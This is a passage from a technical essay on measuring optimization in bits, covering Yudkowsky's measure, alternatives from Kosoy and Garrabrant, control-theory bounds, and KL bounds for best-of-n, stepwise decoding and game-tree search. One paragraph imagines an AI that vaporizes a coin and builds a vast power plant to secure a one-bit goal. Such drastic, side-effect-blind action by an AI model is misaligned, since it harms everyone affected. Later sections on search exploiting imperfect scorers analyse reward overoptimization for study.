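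The score depends on how surprising the result would be if there were no optimizer, so being able to predict what the optimizer will do doesn't lower it. Someone else had objected that a programmer who knows where their optimization algorithm will end up isn't surprised by the result, so by this measure the algorithm would seem to have stopped optimizing. But that is the programmer's surprise given that the algorithm runs. Similarly, the robot's owner can be certain that the robot will tidy the room, and the score is still 11 bits. Learning that the room would almost surely have stayed untidy without the robot raises the score.

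I think this reply works, but it moves the problem to the default. A program that samples from a language model uses a sequence of pseudorandom numbers, and anyone who knows the seed can work out which draft the base policy would have written. The default probability of doing at least as well is then either 0 or 1, so the score is infinite or zero. For language models, everyone can agree to treat the seed as unknown. It is harder to say what to treat as unknown about a room, and harder still about an economy.

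Yudkowsky also wanted to use the score as evidence that an optimizer was present. A reader compared this to a known fallacy about p-values, because the score counts the actual outcome together with every better one. Suppose we know that any optimizer present would achieve at least 100 bits. Then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though the default would do at least that well only once in 1,024 attempts.

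### Objections about effort, and Kosoy's measure

Suppose one button produces the best possible world by your preferences and another, equally easy to press, produces a taco. Pressing the first seems to show vastly more optimization power, but the difference again depends on the default. If the default is that somebody presses one of the two buttons at random, the best world scores 1 bit and the taco scores 0. The difference is enormous only when the default ranges over all the ways the world might have been.

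The objection is still right that the score leaves out effort, as Yudkowsky intended. In the discussion of his essay, a reader compared two tasks that both require an output of ten million bits. The first is to make no two consecutive bits the same, and the second is to make a file that plays as a nice song. Only two strings satisfy the first condition, so success scores 9,999,999 bits. The song scores fewer because there are many more nice songs. Yet a few lines of code solve the first task. Yudkowsky replied that it looks easy only to a mind that spots the pattern. The alternating string is the harder target for someone who tries strings at random and learns only whether each one passes.

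That is a fair defense of the number as a measure of how small a target is. It also means that a high score doesn't show that a system searched hard. A system with a low score can still have changed the world a great deal. Another reader gives the example of an AI whose only goal is that a certain coin not land heads. It can score at most about one bit, even if it vaporizes the coin and then builds a vast power plant around the sun to keep checking that the coin is gone. This example seems to me the most important one for safety, because it shows that optimization power measures movement along one ranking and leaves out every side effect that the ranking ignores.

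Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, proposed a measure that does account for computational work. It scores a policy, a complete rule for choosing actions from past observations, rather than an outcome. The default is roughly a randomly written program, with a probability of 2^−C, where C combines the program's length, the memory it uses and the logarithm of its running time. Because C depends on the logarithm of running time, searching through 2^k possibilities raises C about as much as writing k bits directly into the program.

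A policy has a score of at least g if there is some goal and some set of assumptions about the world for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

C(policy) ≥ C(goal) + C(assumptions) + g.

Kosoy measures the complexity of the assumptions with a KL divergence from a standard prior. With the goal and assumptions fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's measure applied to policies. The alternating string now scores about zero because a short program produces it. Subtracting the goal's complexity also prevents a policy from scoring high on a goal that just lists everything the policy does. Such a goal is about as complex as the policy, so g is about zero.

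If each doubling of the running time adds one unit to C, drawing 64 drafts instead of one adds roughly six. Selection bits therefore appear again as a limit on what the extra drafts can contribute. The measure is far from practical use, however, because it requires a claim about every program that could do as well. Kosoy listed the difficulty of computing g as an open problem.

### Measures that use how much better an outcome is

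Yudkowsky's score depends only on the order of the outcomes, so an action with lower expected utility can have higher optimization power. Suppose three outcomes are equally likely by default and have utilities of 0, 3 and 4. One action always produces the middle outcome, for an expected utility of 3. Another produces the worst half the time and the best half the time, for an expected utility of 2. The first action scores log₂(3/2), or 0.58 bits, while the second averages half of log₂ 3, or 0.79 bits.

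To correct this, a measure has to use utilities, which have no natural zero or unit. Two utility scales can describe the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit describe the same temperatures. Alex Altair encountered this problem in 2012. In the later two-distribution form of his proposal, the score is the rise in expected utility divided by the absolute value of the starting expected utility. If the average quality of drafts rises from 5 to 8, the score is 0.6. Adding 100 to every quality rating changes no preference but lowers the score to about 0.03.

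MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel tried measuring utility from the worst outcome. They replaced Yudkowsky's fraction with the share of default expected utility, measured this way, that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. The score doesn't depend on the unit or zero point of the utility scale, but it depends too much on the worst outcome, even if that outcome has no chance of happening. In the example above, the best outcome scores 0.81 bits, and adding an outcome with utility −1,000 and probability zero raises that score to 1.58. They warned that such an outcome could make the score arbitrarily low, but by their formula the score approaches Yudkowsky's original, losing the information about utility that the variant was meant to add.

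After this they listed what a good measure should do. It compares a default distribution with the distribution that an action achieves, given a utility function, and should meet six formal conditions:

1. Small changes in the probabilities or utilities never make the score jump.
2. Multiplying all utilities by the same positive number leaves the score unchanged.
3. Adding the same number to all utilities leaves it unchanged.
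4. If expected utility is the same as under the default, the score is zero.
5. Higher expected utility always means a higher score.
6. If an action is a random mixture of two others, its score is the same mixture of their scores.

The last condition, convex-linearity, holds exactly when each outcome has its own score and an action's score is the average of its outcomes' scores. This property was part of the appeal of an analogy with information theory. A seventh, informal requirement was that the measure be "interesting and not weird". It should provide information beyond expected utility, and odd details such as impossible outcomes shouldn't determine its value.

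Their Proposition 1 shows that the six formal conditions leave very little room. By convex-linearity, the score is an average of some number attached to each outcome. By the fifth condition, those averages must rank all actions in the same order as expected utility does. A standard theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern then implies that the numbers are themselves utilities for the same preferences, up to the choice of zero and unit. The fourth condition fixes the zero at the default's expected utility. Only the unit is left, so the measure must have the form

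(expected utility achieved − expected utility by default) / unit,

where the unit may depend on the default and the preferences.

This is much less than one might hope for from a new theory of optimization. As they acknowledge, it doesn't prove that every such measure is uninformative, because a clever choice of unit might still help. A reader of their earlier essay had suggested one candidate, the standard deviation of utility under the default. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 drafts is about 2.3 standard deviations above average. That figure is sensible to report, but it is no longer measured in bits.

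Yudkowsky's measure satisfies the two rescaling conditions and convex-linearity but fails the other three. It fails the fourth because an unselected draft scores 1.44 bits, and the earlier gamble shows that it fails the fifth. It also fails continuity. When a slightly worse outcome improves just enough to tie with the one achieved, the score jumps because the worse outcome's whole default probability starts to count. Altair has since argued that optimization should concern only an ordering, and that agents need utilities when they choose between gambles. Someone who agrees can accept these failures, since a ranking alone doesn't determine whether a sure middle outcome is better than a gamble.

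### Garrabrant's least disturbance

Scott Garrabrant's proposal gives up convex-linearity and keeps the other five formal conditions. It starts from disturbance, a measure of how much an action changes the distribution of outcomes, without regard to whether the change is good. The amount of optimization is the smallest disturbance that would have achieved an expected utility at least as high:

OP = min KL(default ‖ p′), over all p′ at least as good as what the action achieved.

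An action that changes a great deal without any benefit scores zero, because the default was just as good. If the action lowers expected utility, the score is negative, and its size is the least disturbance needed to restore the original level. The alphabetical scorer gets no credit for moving the output distribution a long way, because it doesn't improve quality.

The KL divergence here averages over the default distribution, the opposite of the usual direction in work on best-of-n. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel note that other measures of disturbance are possible. The choice makes a large difference even for a coin, where heads is the better outcome and the default is a fair toss.

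| Chance of heads | Yudkowsky (bits) | KL from base (bits) | Garrabrant (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 2.33 |
| 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.99 | 3.98 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

Yudkowsky's measure and the usual KL divergence hardly change once the probability of heads passes 99%, because both can reach at most one bit for a fair coin. Garrabrant's measure keeps rising as tails becomes rarer. If a system tosses the coin 64 times and reports heads unless every toss came up tails, it scores 31 bits, and each further toss adds half a bit. At that stage the score mostly reflects reliability, so it could suit an application where the last rare failures matter, but it is a poor guide to how unusual the results are.

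The coin also shows the effect of giving up convex-linearity. Suppose we use the 99% coin half the time and the fair coin otherwise. Their scores average 1.16 bits, but the mixture comes up heads 74.5% of the time and scores only 0.20 bits. We can no longer assign a score to each toss and average those scores to get the total.

### Utility as description length

A different way to connect utility with bits comes from John Wentworth's *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). In information theory, an efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that a model considers likely. An outcome with probability m takes −log₂ m bits. Wentworth builds a model in which better outcomes are more likely, with m(x) proportional to 2^(αu(x)), where u is utility and α is any positive number. The description of outcome x then takes

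log₂ Z − α·u(x) bits,

where log₂ Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Raising expected utility and shortening the average description are therefore the same task.

The number of bits depends on α, which can be set freely, and on the scale used for utility. If draft quality rises from 5 to 8 on a ten-point scale and α is 1, the description gets 3 bits shorter. If the same drafts are graded out of 100, it gets 30 bits shorter. Wentworth points out this freedom himself, and his aim was to interpret goals rather than to measure how well a system achieves them. But it makes the bit count unusable as a measure, because, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* makes explicit, the "bits" are only units of utility. One commenter suggested that real systems choose better options with higher probability instead of always taking the best, and that this could give the scale a meaning,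 but nobody in the exchange had a way to find that scale.

In Wentworth's formulation, the average description length equals the entropy of the outcomes (the average number of bits needed to specify which one occurred) plus the KL divergence from the achieved distribution to the model. A system can shorten the description by making the world more predictable or by making it more like the model. A smaller divergence here means more optimization, because the outcomes are compared with a target, not with the base policy.

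### What a controller gains by looking

The first of those two routes, making the world more predictable, has a known limit. Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, considered a controller that acts once on a system in an uncertain state. A blind controller, like a hand brake, does the same thing regardless of the state, or chooses at random. A sighted one can look first. They proved that

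entropy reduction ≤ best blind reduction + I,

where I is the mutual information between the state and the action, meaning how many bits the action reveals about the state. Beyond what blind control could do, each bit of entropy removed requires at least one bit of information about the system.

The proof works one action at a time. In the cases where a sighted controller takes a given action, it behaves like a blind controller that always takes that action, except that its starting states span a narrower range. Within those cases, it can do no better than the best blind reduction. Its advantage comes entirely from sorting the cases by action, and the mutual information measures how much it sorted them.

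*When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* describes a guessing game. A computer picks a random five-bit string, and the player enters a guess. If the guess matches, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise, it outputs the string it picked. A player who sees none of the string can reduce the output's entropy only from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the whole string can match it every time and reduce the entropy to zero.

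The follow-up, *Proof Explained*, considers a player who sees four of the five bits and reduces the entropy to 2.83 bits. The best blind reduction in this game is 1 bit, so the theorem implies that the player used at least 1.17 bits of information. The player actually used 4, which shows how loose the limit can be. The blind figure is 1 bit rather than 0.06 because the theorem requires the maximum over all starting distributions, including one where the computer chooses only between 00000 and 11111. Using the player's actual starting distribution would make the theorem false, because in a game where wrong guesses scramble the string, a blind player increases the entropy, and a sighted player's advantage over a blind one can exceed the information used.

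Applying this to optimization requires two qualifications. Entropy doesn't measure how good an outcome is, so a controller that always produces the worst outcome gets as much credit as one that always produces the best. The limit also depends on what counts as optimization. A reader answering Wentworth's question in *How Many Bits Of Optimization Can One Bit Of Observation Unlock?* described a channel that carries a million-bit message, but only for someone who enters a 50-bit password. A controller that knows the password can send all million bits, while one that doesn't can send only about a billionth of a bit on average. *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* concludes that the gain per observed bit can be arbitrarily large, provided the world already contains something like this lock. This doesn't contradict Touchette and Lloyd. If such a lock is put on a system's state,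 their maximum for blind controllers includes the case where the password happens to be fixed and the controller enters it, so the baseline is already huge.

*Do-Divergence* gives a related limit by comparing a controller with a blind copy that takes each action just as often as the controller but ignores its observations. The KL divergence of the controller's results from the blind copy's results is at most the mutual information between the controller's actions and its observations. In best-of-n, the observations are the n scored drafts and the action is choosing which one to return. The blind copy returns a draft at random, which is the base policy. A choice among n drafts can carry at most log n of information, so the divergence from the base policy is again at most log n. Selection bits therefore also measure the most information about the drafts that the choice between them can convey.

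## Search depth and branching: selection repeated over many steps

Best-of-n chooses once, among complete drafts. A system can also choose repeatedly as it writes. It might generate four versions of the first paragraph, keep the best one, generate four continuations of that, and repeat until the draft is complete. This can move the output much further from the base policy than best-of-n does, even when both generate the same amount of text.

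### Adding divergence over steps

The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each conditional on the steps before it. The likelihood ratio between the selected policy q and the base policy p is therefore a product too, with one factor per step, and its logarithm is a sum. Averaging that sum over the outputs of the selected policy gives the chain rule for KL divergence:

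KL(q ‖ p) = Σₜ E_q [ KL( q(yₜ | earlier steps) ‖ p(yₜ | earlier steps) ) ]

If the system takes the best of n candidates at every step, each step adds at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats of divergence from the base policy. With four candidates that is 0.636 nats per step, so the total over fifty steps is at most 31.8 nats, or 45.9 bits.

Sampling four candidates at each of fifty steps generates 200 steps in total, the same as sampling four complete outputs of fifty steps each. Stepwise selection allows a divergence from the base policy of at most 31.8 nats, while choosing once among four complete outputs allows at most 0.64 nats. A best-of-n system would need about 180 trillion complete outputs to reach the stepwise bound. The stepwise system also applies 100 selection bits, compared with 2 for the single choice, but it calls the scorer 200 times instead of four.

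Beirami and colleagues prove a version for outputs of varying length. The system divides its output into blocks of B tokens (the word fragments that a language model writes one at a time) and picks the best of n candidates for each block. The divergence is then at most

(expected number of blocks) × [ log n − (n − 1)/n ].

The expectation is over outputs of the selected policy. If the scorer gives long answers higher scores, selection makes answers longer, which adds choices and raises the bound further. Using the base policy's average length would leave out this increase.

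*Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (2025) selects blocks of 16 tokens and reports this bound as 2.87 nats with two candidates per block and 27.7 nats with sixteen. A single choice among sixteen complete responses would have a bound of only 1.84 nats. Dividing 27.7 by 1.84 shows that the responses had about 15 blocks.

These are upper bounds and, as with short answers, they can be very loose, because grammar or arithmetic often leaves only one sensible next step. If the base policy is practically certain of 40 of the 50 steps, the four candidates at each of those steps will be identical, and only the other ten steps will contribute to the divergence. The divergence is then at most about 6.4 nats, although the selection bits still total 100.

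### Scoring unfinished outputs

Stepwise selection needs a scorer that can grade unfinished outputs. Beirami and colleagues assume that one exists, and their bound holds however the scorer works, but the quality of the result depends on the scorer. A test suite can't run half a program, and a reward model trained on complete answers may give meaningless scores to a first sentence.

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023), which introduced blockwise selection of this kind, trains a separate "prefix scorer". Ideally, this scorer gives the value of an unfinished output, which is the average final reward if the base policy wrote the rest. A promising opening then scores well even if it contains nothing impressive yet.

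How much such a scorer helps depends on how the reward builds up. Suppose the output is fifty tosses of a fair coin and the reward is the number of heads. Taking the best of four tosses at each step gives heads 15 times out of 16, or about 47 heads on average. Taking the best of four complete sequences gives only about 29. Finding a sequence with at least 47 heads by drawing complete sequences at random would take about 54 billion draws on average. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyzes this kind of reward, in which symbols are independent and each adds its own amount. The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with length when selecting between whole sequences, but not when selecting symbol by symbol.

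Now suppose the reward is 1 if the number of heads is even and 0 otherwise. Every unfinished sequence has a value of one half, so the first 49 choices are random even with a perfect value function. The last choice makes the number of heads even 15 times out of 16, as often as picking the best of four complete sequences would. The divergence is 0.46 nats, again with 100 selection bits. Counting choices greatly overstates the optimization here because nearly all of them are between equally good options.

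Most real tasks fall between these two cases. Beirami and colleagues remark that blockwise selection generally reaches similar trade-offs between reward and KL divergence with a tenth as many candidates. The chain rule makes a saving of this size plausible. Five choices among four candidates have a combined KL bound of 3.18 nats, almost the same as the 3.17 nats for one choice among 64 complete drafts, and they require a sixteenth of the generated text. A small n in a stepwise system therefore doesn't imply weak optimization. Although the KL bounds are nearly equal, the five small choices total ten selection bits and the single large choice six.

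*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* notes that its blockwise method can also start returning text sooner than best-of-n, because it has to wait for only one block instead of every full draft.

### Counting the nodes of a search tree

The stepwise selection described so far commits to each choice immediately, whereas a tree search looks ahead before choosing. The root of the tree is the current situation, and each branch is a possible action. The search stops at the leaves, where an evaluation function scores the situations reached. With b branches at every node and a depth of d, the tree has b^d leaves.

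A chess player has about 35 legal moves on average, according to Marsland (1986), *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. A program that looks six moves ahead, three for each side, therefore faces a tree with 35⁶ leaves, or about 1.8 billion. The base-2 logarithm of that count is 30.8, which measures the size of the tree. The amount of optimization in the move played is much smaller, because the program chooses only one of about 35 moves. Relative to a uniform random choice, that move carries at most log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits, however far ahead the program looked.

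The leaves also differ from the drafts in best-of-n because the opponent makes half of the moves, so the program can't simply pick the leaf with the highest value. Minimax search treats the program as choosing the highest value at its own turns and the opponent as choosing the lowest at theirs. For a six-step plan without an opponent, 30.8 bits would be a reasonable count of selection bits, because the plan would be one of 1.8 billion and carrying it out would mean making six choices of 5.1 bits each.

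The number of leaves depends on the algorithm too. Alpha-beta pruning skips branches that can't affect the decision. Once the program finds one reply that makes a move worse than an alternative it already has, the exact badness of the move no longer matters, and it can ignore the other replies. Marsland gives Knuth and Moore's formula for the fewest leaves that such a search can examine:

b^⌈d/2⌉ + b^⌊d/2⌋ − 1,

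where the brackets round d/2 up and down. For b = 35 and d = 6 this is 85,749.

The formula counts the leaves needed for two proofs. To show that it can secure a certain value, the program needs one good move at each of its own turns but has to check every reply, which takes 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 × 1 × 35 = 42,875 leaves. To show that it can't do better, it has to check every move of its own but needs only one good reply to each. That takes another 42,875 leaves, and the two sets have one leaf in common.

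The program reaches this minimum only if it examines the best move first at every node, which would require knowing the answer in advance. Real programs have to guess, and may first try captures or a move that has just refuted another line. Good guesses can reduce the work by a factor of up to about 21,000 without changing the value the program computes for the position. The logarithm of the number of leaves falls from 30.8 to 16.4, so by that measure a better-designed program would appear to optimize less.

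For any search, we should report at least the number of nodes examined, which measures effort; the number of alternatives at the root, which limits what a single decision can select; and the divergence of the action taken from a stated default.

| Procedure | Work | Selection bits | Bound on KL (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 complete outputs | 200 steps | 2 | 0.92 |
| Best of 4 at each of 50 steps | 200 steps | 100 | 45.9 |
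| One chess move, full search | 1.8 billion leaves | 5.1 | 5.1 (uniform default) |
| One chess move, ideal pruning | 85,749 leaves | 5.1 | 5.1 (uniform default) |

In the chess rows, selection bits are the logarithm of the number of legal moves.

The divergence still accumulates over a game. A program that makes 40 moves, with 35 options each time, can diverge from random play by up to 205 bits. Deeper search doesn't raise this limit, but it can make the chosen moves much better.

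If the default is a strong player's habits, a move that player would choose 60% of the time carries only 0.74 bits. A move the player would choose one time in 10,000 carries 13.3 bits, well above the 5.1-bit limit, which applies only when the default is uniform.

### AlphaGo Zero and the network's prior

When a program combines search with a neural network, the natural base policy is the probability distribution the network assigns to moves before the search begins, usually called the prior. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Its network outputs a prior over moves and an estimate of the probability of winning.

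The search runs many simulations, each of which starts at the current position and follows promising moves until it reaches a position the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the search updates the average value of every move along the path. The program then chooses its move according to how often the simulations visited each option. During self-play training, it used 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds.

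Silver and colleagues also entered the network in a tournament without any search. It always played its most probable move and reached an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, the program reached 5,185. On this scale, a 200-point gap means the stronger player wins about 75% of games. The 2,130-point gap here would mean the network alone wins about one game in 200,000, if the scale can be trusted that far. AlphaGo Fan, the earlier version that beat the European champion in 2015, was rated at 3,144 with its own search.

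The network was the same in both cases, so search accounts for the difference. But the ratings measure success in games, not change in behavior. A player can gain many points by changing only a few decisive moves.

### How visit counts set a KL penalty

Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show how the number of simulations relates to departure from the prior. At each node, AlphaZero-style search visits the move a with the highest value of

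Q(a) + c · π(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Here Q(a) is the move's average value so far, π(a) is its prior probability, n(a) is its visit count, N is the total visit count and c is a constant. The second term gives a larger bonus to moves with high prior probability and few visits. AlphaZero's designers chose this term by hand.

Let A be the number of legal moves, and define a move's share of the visits as y(a) = (1 + n(a))/(A + N). The added 1 avoids division by zero. The bonus can then be written as λ·π(a)/y(a), where

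λ = c·√N / (A + N).

Now consider the problem of choosing shares y to maximize

Σ y(a)·Q(a) − λ · KL(π ‖ y).

If λ is treated as fixed, the derivative of this expression with respect to y(a) is Q(a) + λ·π(a)/y(a), which is the quantity the search maximizes. Each simulation therefore goes to the move for which a small increase in share would raise the expression most, and over many simulations the visit shares approach the solution. Grill and colleagues prove that if the solution stays fixed, no move's share differs from it by more than (A − 1)/(A + N), where A is the number of moves and N the number of simulations. For 35 moves and 1,600 simulations, that is about two percentage points.

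The search therefore behaves as if there were a penalty for moving away from the prior, with a weight λ that depends on the number of visits N. Once N is well above the number of legal moves, λ is close to c/√N, so quadrupling the number of simulations roughly halves it. As simulations increase, the search goes from staying near the network's prior to relying mostly on the values it has found.

To see how this translates into divergence, suppose there are two moves. The better move has a value of 0.6 and a prior probability of 10%, the other has a value of 0.5, and c is 1. If the values stay fixed, the exact solution to the problem is as follows.

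| Simulations | log₂ of simulations | Penalty λ | Share of the better move | KL from the prior (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 0.264 | 15% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 0.098 | 32% | 0.27 |
| 1,600 | 10.6 | 0.025 | 78% | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 13.3 | 0.010 | 91% | 2.61 |

The divergence cannot exceed 3.32 bits, the value reached by always playing a move that the prior chooses 10% of the time. If the prior had instead given the better move 90%, the limit would be 0.15 bits, and ten thousand simulations would do little more than confirm the network's first choice. More search changes behavior only to the extent that its result differs from the prior.

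The constant c also matters. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) points out that, with a fixed number of simulations, a very large c approximately reproduces the prior, while a c near zero gives the move with the highest estimated value. Two programs that do the same amount of search can therefore diverge from the network by very different amounts. The paper uses this to build strong, human-like players by learning the prior from human games and keeping the search close to it.

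The penalty uses forward KL divergence, which averages over the prior, so every move that the prior allows keeps some share. KL divergence in the usual direction would instead give the tilted policy, with shares proportional to π(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ). Grill and colleagues show that UCT, an older search formula, corresponds to a different divergence, although its penalty also shrinks roughly as 1/√N. A value of λ from game search is therefore not comparable with the KL penalty coefficient in a language model's training.

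Visit counts also lag behind what the search has found. If a simulation finds an excellent move late, the move needs many more visits before its share reflects that. Grill and colleagues computed the exact solution from the values and used it in place of the visit shares. Their version reliably outperformed the original in several domains, most clearly when there were few simulations. The same search can thus support different amounts of selection, depending on how the program turns its results into a move.

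### Beam search against an imperfect step scorer

All of this takes the scorer's values as given, but a search that looks further ahead also has more opportunities to find the scorer's mistakes. Marsland describes a chess version of this problem called the horizon effect. A program that is about to lose its queen can put pawns in the way, which delays the capture beyond the depth of the search, where the evaluation function no longer registers it. In Marsland's example, even an eight-move search might show that giving up four pawns saves the queen, when in fact the program loses the queen as well.

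Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, found something similar in a language model that solved high-school competition mathematics. Their scorer was a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. They first trained one on public data but found it easy to exploit, even with best-of-n. They then had the language model finish many partial solutions, recorded how often the answers were correct, and trained another scorer to estimate how likely the model was to reach a correct answer from an unfinished solution.

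They used this scorer for beam search, which develops several partial solutions at once. The system writes N first steps, keeps the N/M highest-scoring ones, writes M continuations of each, and repeats. It then adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer and returns the answer with the highest total.

The argument that best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely extends to beam search. Beam search can make a particular T-step solution at most N·M^(T−1) times as likely to appear among the final candidates. With N = 256, M = 4 and T = 10, the limit is 26 bits, compared with 8 bits for sampling 256 independent solutions, which generates about the same amount of text.

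With small budgets, beam search did significantly better than best-of-n. As the budget grew toward 256 solutions, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell below best-of-n. Snell and colleagues also tested lookahead search, which generates up to three further steps before scoring each candidate. This should have improved the scores, but with the same budget it generally did worst of all. Some selected solutions ended in repetitive steps with little content, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests that the search had found outputs the scorer overrated.

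The results varied widely with question difficulty, which the averages don't show. On easier questions, beam search got worse as the budget increased, while best-of-n did not. Beam search was consistently better on moderately hard questions, and no method helped much on the hardest. Snell and colleagues suggest that the scorer is mostly right about easy questions, so further selection mainly amplifies its errors, whereas on harder questions the model needs guidance to reach a correct answer at all. By choosing the method according to difficulty, they nearly beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 sampled solutions per question.

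### Later results on step scorers

More recent work mostly finds that whether deeper search is worthwhile depends on the scorer. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026) compared two scorers in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, using 5,975 questions from ten subjects and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One scorer was perplexity, a measure of how predictable the text is to the model that wrote it, and the other was a trained process reward model. They increased the beam width from 1 to 4, which meant choosing from up to 16 candidates per step.

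| Model | Change with perplexity (points) | Accuracy with process reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | about 0 | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama | −5.4 | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral | −3.9 | 42.3% → 51.2% |

The number of candidates was the same for both scorers, so selection bits can't explain the difference. Dalal and colleagues propose a formula that might. Suppose one candidate is correct, the others are wrong, and the scorer adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every score. If the correct candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, the largest useful number of candidates is about

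1 + exp( Δ² / 2σ² ).

The scorer can therefore support about (Δ/σ)²/2 nats of selection at each step. Small improvements in the scorer can justify much more search, since a Δ/σ ratio of 1 supports fewer than three candidates, 2.33 supports 16, and 3 supports about 90.

The formula's threshold is the point at which the best-scoring wrong candidate is expected to match the correct one. But in the same model, the correct candidate still wins more often than any particular wrong one, so selection beats picking at random from the pool, however many candidates there are. Random noise of this kind can make search useless, but it can't produce Llama's loss of 5.4 points. That would require a scorer that systematically rates some wrong steps above correct ones, for example because they are fluent. The experiments stopped at 16 candidates per step because wider beams required too much compute, so they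 don't show where the process reward model would have stopped helping.

Other results are mixed. *Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model guided by a process reward model was about as accurate as the 32-billion-parameter version on three mathematics datasets. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) found that tree search used more compute than best-of-n without beating it, though it tested only 23 problems. The step scores estimated value poorly and became less reliable deeper into a solution, which plausibly explains the result. Best-of-n avoids much of this problem because it scores only complete solutions.

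A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), cites experiments in which tree search outperformed simple ranking only when the reward model was at least 90% accurate. The required accuracy presumably varies with the task and solution length.

Length matters because a scorer's errors accumulate over steps, as divergence does. If these errors make a bad continuation 10% too likely at every step, then after fifty steps a bad path is about 117 times as likely as it should be. Moitra, Risteski and Foster (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, call this error amplification and show that seemingly harmless errors can cause standard methods to fail badly. Their alternative sometimes removes steps it has already accepted. It treats generation as a random walk on the tree of partial outputs, in which the base policy and the scorer together set the odds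 of moving forward or backward. They prove that this makes the method more robust to the scorer's errors.

Sampling more candidates per step can't always compensate for a search that can't go back. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) constructs a case in which a search that keeps only one partial solution discards the best path with probability at least 3/4, however many candidates it samples. The selection bits grow without limit as the number of candidates increases, but the search still usually misses the best answer.

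## Divergence and computation: when one predicts the other

For rewind-and-repeat, which keeps writing drafts until one passes a test, the expected number of drafts is exactly e^KL, where KL is the divergence from the base policy, so the divergence predicts the computation. The same formula is roughly correct for any system that uses the base policy only as a source of complete drafts. For other systems, it can overestimate or underestimate the computation by an enormous factor.

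### What it costs to imitate a policy with base-policy drafts

Suppose a researcher wants to estimate some property of a target policy, such as its average answer length, but can sample only from the base policy. With importance sampling, the researcher can draw drafts from the base policy and weight each one by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the target divided by its probability under the base policy. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that this takes about e^L drafts, where L is the KL divergence of the target from the base policy, if the log of the ratio stays close to its average, L, across the target's own outputs. If the log-ratio typically differs from L by s nats, somewhat more than e^(L+s) drafts are enough and somewhat fewer than e^(L−s) are not.

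If nearly all of the target's outputs are about e^L times as likely under the target as under the base policy, then their total probability under the base policy is only about e^−L. A researcher who draws far fewer than e^L drafts from the base policy will probably see none of these outputs, and reweighting can't recover outputs that were never drawn. The two bounds leave open what happens between them. For rare events, *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) covers this range with a single necessary and sufficient condition.

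The earlier system, which took the best of four coin tosses at each of fifty steps, produces heads 15 times out of 16. Its divergence from a fair coin over all fifty steps is 23.0 nats, so the rule gives about 9.4 billion complete sequences. But the log-ratio typically deviates by 4.6 nats, which changes that number by a factor of about 100 in either direction. "Concentrated" only means that deviations are small compared with L, and such deviations can still change the number of sequences by a large factor.

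The older practice was to choose the sample size from the variance of the estimate, which for this coin would mean about 2.2 trillion sequences. Chatterjee and Diaconis argue that this sample size is often far larger than necessary for good performance, because a few extremely rare sequences with huge weights dominate the variance.

Producing outputs with exactly the target's distribution takes even more computation. Von Neumann's rejection sampling accepts each base draft with probability equal to its likelihood ratio (target over base) divided by M, the maximum likelihood ratio. It accepts one draft in M on average, so the computation needed depends on the largest ratio for any output rather than on an average over outputs.

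| Target policy | KL (nats) | Drafts by e^KL | Drafts for exact rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 64 complete drafts | 3.17 | 24 | 64 |
| Fifty tosses, 15/16 heads | 23.0 | 9.4 billion | 45 trillion |
| Best of 4 at each of 50 varied steps | 31.8 | 6.6 × 10¹³ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

In *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, Block and Polyanskiy (2023) studied how many drafts are needed when the selected draft's distribution only has to be within total variation ε of the target. If all one knows is that the divergence is at most D, roughly exp(D/ε) drafts are enough, and some targets need about that many, which is far more than e^D. For example, suppose a policy writes an ordinary draft 90% of the time and otherwise returns one particular text whose base probability is e^−100. Its divergence is about 9.7 nats, which the e^D rule would convert to 16,000 drafts. But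 the ordinary part needs only one draft, and the special text needs about e^100. KL divergence averages over the two cases, so it predicts the number of drafts only when most of the target's outputs are about equally hard to find.

The last row of the table is the fifty-step system from the previous section, which generates only 200 steps. Imitating it with complete drafts would take about 6.6 × 10¹³ drafts, or 3.3 × 10¹⁵ steps. So e^KL estimates the computation needed to reach a result by generating complete drafts, and a system that can grade unfinished work may need almost none of that computation.

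### Divergence as the price of deliberation

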